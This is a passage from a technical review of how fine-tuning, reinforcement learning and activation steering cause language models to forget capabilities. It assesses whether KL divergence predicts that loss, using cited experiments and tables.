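Other results also count against the selective-update theory. RL that learns only from correct answers still updates on prompts where every answer is correct, so skipping mastered questions can't be essential to limiting forgetting. Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on the original model's own correct answers, which excluded any question it had failed in all five attempts. The trained model still forgot a lot, so skipping impossible questions isn't enough to prevent forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed such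 questions before RL, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though each of their results comes from a single run.

Both groups found that GRPO usually caused little forgetting even without a KL penalty. This is compatible with the distance account, in which forgetting depends on how far the model moves, because RL often keeps the model close to its starting point without a penalty. *RL's Razor* used no penalty either. The penalty did matter in some cases. Without it, the model of Lai and colleagues became unstable on later tasks. When that model reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2% on a test for hallucinated objects without the penalty and 88.5% with it.

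### Where the correlation weakens

Chen and colleagues checked the distance account on their two smallest models. In the table, "own answers" means supervised training on the original model's correct answers, and "outside answers" means training on a larger model's answers. "Loss" is the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, and "KL" is KL(p‖q) on the new task.

| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Loss | Outside answers: KL | Loss | RL: KL | Loss |
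|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

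RL had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the lower KL caused more forgetting in four of the six rows. The overall correlation was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation. A KL limit doesn't carry over from one task to another. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on general knowledge, but less than one point at a KL of 34.9 on Countdown with RL.

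The "own answers" method is close to an oracle test for language models, because a model's own correct answers follow the conditioned distribution. Models trained this way still forgot a lot, but they also ended up far from the originals, with KLs as high as 896, so the result need not contradict the digit experiment. Training on data close to the model's original distribution doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to it, especially at a high learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task.

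*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports mixed results. Forgetting increased with KL divergence under evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those that score well. But under GRPO, old abilities stayed stable over a wide range of KL divergence.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents. On invented news stories, all four correlations between KL and forgetting were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical papers, three of the four were negative. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the relationship.

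Their experiments with learning rates are more informative. At the rate that taught Qwen 2.5 7B the most about the news stories, its score on the new facts rose from 15.5% to 40.9%, but its math score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%. At a lower rate, the score on the new facts was 4.6 points lower, at 36.3%, but the math score was about 21 points higher, at 45.2%.

Which skills a model loses also depends on how it learned them. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged math, coding and instruction following, which the models had largely acquired in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Benchmark scores that rose more in post-training tended to fall more in fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. The average KL on the new documents does not show which skills are fragile.

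### Measuring distance on the right prompts

*RL's Razor* measures KL on the new task, so it doesn't require a list of everything the model could do before. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this works only when the old and new tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models with RL on a sequence of recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found that the models forgot substantially. GRPO's usual KL penalty, which covers only the current task, didn't prevent the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

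They also prove a guarantee for KL measured on the old task. With pass/fail grading, the average score on a set of prompts can change by at most

√(KL(p‖q)/2),

where the KL covers whole replies to those same prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the loss to 10 percentage points. Limiting it to one point requires 0.0002 nats, and at 2 nats or more the formula guarantees nothing. Smaller changes do preserve capability in this sense, but few useful interventions are small enough for the guarantee to help.

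Capability can be measured by log loss, the average surprise at the correct answer. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that when the old model's predictions match the data perfectly, the increase in loss equals KL(p‖q) on the old task. But some of that increase can come from forgetting memorized training examples, which doesn't necessarily reduce what the model knows.

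Conflict between tasks also affects how much capability a model keeps. In *CFA* (2026), RL on four text-only models changed average scores on other benchmarks by less than one point. But when a model learned arithmetic with swapped operator meanings, its accuracy on ordinary grade-school math fell from 25.5% to 13.8%. RL can also cause severe forgetting without such a direct conflict. In the CoKL experiment, chat training nearly eliminated a small model's math ability.

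Activation steering, guidance and filtering don't change the weights, so they can't cause this kind of forgetting. They affect only the replies they act on, and the relevant KL divergence is measured on benign inputs.

### Steering within a capability limit

Raj tested how much steering could change behavior within a fixed limit on capability loss. For each behavior, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2, including zero. A strength qualified if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for capability loss was within the limit on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. Raj selected the qualifying strength with the largest effect, then measured its effect and capability loss again on new questions without changing the setting.

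With a limit of one percentage point, the procedure chose no steering for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both checks. With a limit of three points, 40 of the 56 passed, and with five points, 43 did. Most of the benefit of a looser limit came between one and three points.

The change in behavior carried over to new questions. Across all 109 distinct settings, including those that later failed the capability check, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still had a clear effect, so nearly all the failures were on capability.

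Some of those failures may not reflect a real loss of capability. If steering switched 5% of answers between correct and incorrect, the margin of error on 1,500 questions would be about 1.1 points. A setting with no true loss would then usually fail a one-point limit on at least one of the three benchmarks.

Raj's results also support the claim that smaller changes preserve more capability. The larger a steering vector was relative to the model's normal activations, the worse the model tended to become at predicting Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82). Like the correlation between damage and accuracy in the COAST experiments, this correlation may partly reflect how strongly the model was steered. It doesn't show that one direction is safer than another at the same size.

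### Comparing methods at equal effect

Suppose one method removes 40% of an assistant's insults and lowers math accuracy by one point, while another removes 80% and lowers it by three. The first loses less accuracy per insult removed, but that may not hold when both remove the same number. For small changes, the effect grows in proportion to steering strength, while KL grows with its square. Doubling the first method's strength to match the second's 80% would lower accuracy by four points if the loss follows KL, making the first method worse, but by only two if the loss is proportional to strength, making it better. The published figures can't settle the question, because the methods have different effects.

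Separate papers also use different models, prompts and graders, and their models start with different shares of acceptable replies. Raising that share from 10% to 20% is a different task from raising it from 80% to 90%.

A fair comparison tunes every method to the same effect, then measures how much capability each loses on the same benign inputs. *RL's Razor* compares two kinds of training this way, and RL lost less. Matching the effects is unnecessary when one method has a stronger effect and also loses less capability, as RL did on Countdown and a written instruction did in Bao and colleagues' comparison with steering vectors.

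Developers can also set the same limit on capability loss for each method and compare the effects. Padmanabhan and colleagues allowed a drop of about five points on each of three benchmarks and chose the best learning rate for each method within that limit. On the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 36.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 44.2% with their method, DiSC. DiSC trains the model to predict a sentence as the original model would after reading the preceding text. This gives the model the new information while keeping its predictions close to the original's.

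These comparisons each cover only one or two families of methods. They can't rank steering, training, guidance, filtering and prompting against one another.

### Equal distances, unequal harm

Even on the right prompts, KL doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose a model introduces its answers with "The answer is" half the time and "It's" the other half. Shifting this to 90% and 10% produces a KL of 0.37 nats without making any answer wrong. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time could fall to 57% with the same KL. In a real example, the two compressed versions of Gemma-3-4B that Felicio compared had the same KL, but one gained accuracy and the other lost it.

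An average can also hide severe damage to a small group of users. If an intervention makes the assistant refuse every question about one medical condition, and these questions make up one in 1,000 prompts, benchmark accuracy would fall by at most about 0.1 percentage points. If each affected reply moved by 10 nats, the average KL would be only 0.01 nats.

A very small change may also fail to fix the problem, since a model with zero KL from the original keeps all its faults. In the MISVO experiments, the penalty that kept the model closest to the original did worse than unsteered sampling. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty when fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 3B. The penalty raised the math score after training from 23.9% to 36.2%, close to the original 37.2%, but lowered the score on the new facts from 44.6% to 37.4%. On the 7B model, the same penalty recovered only about three of the 25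 points lost in math.
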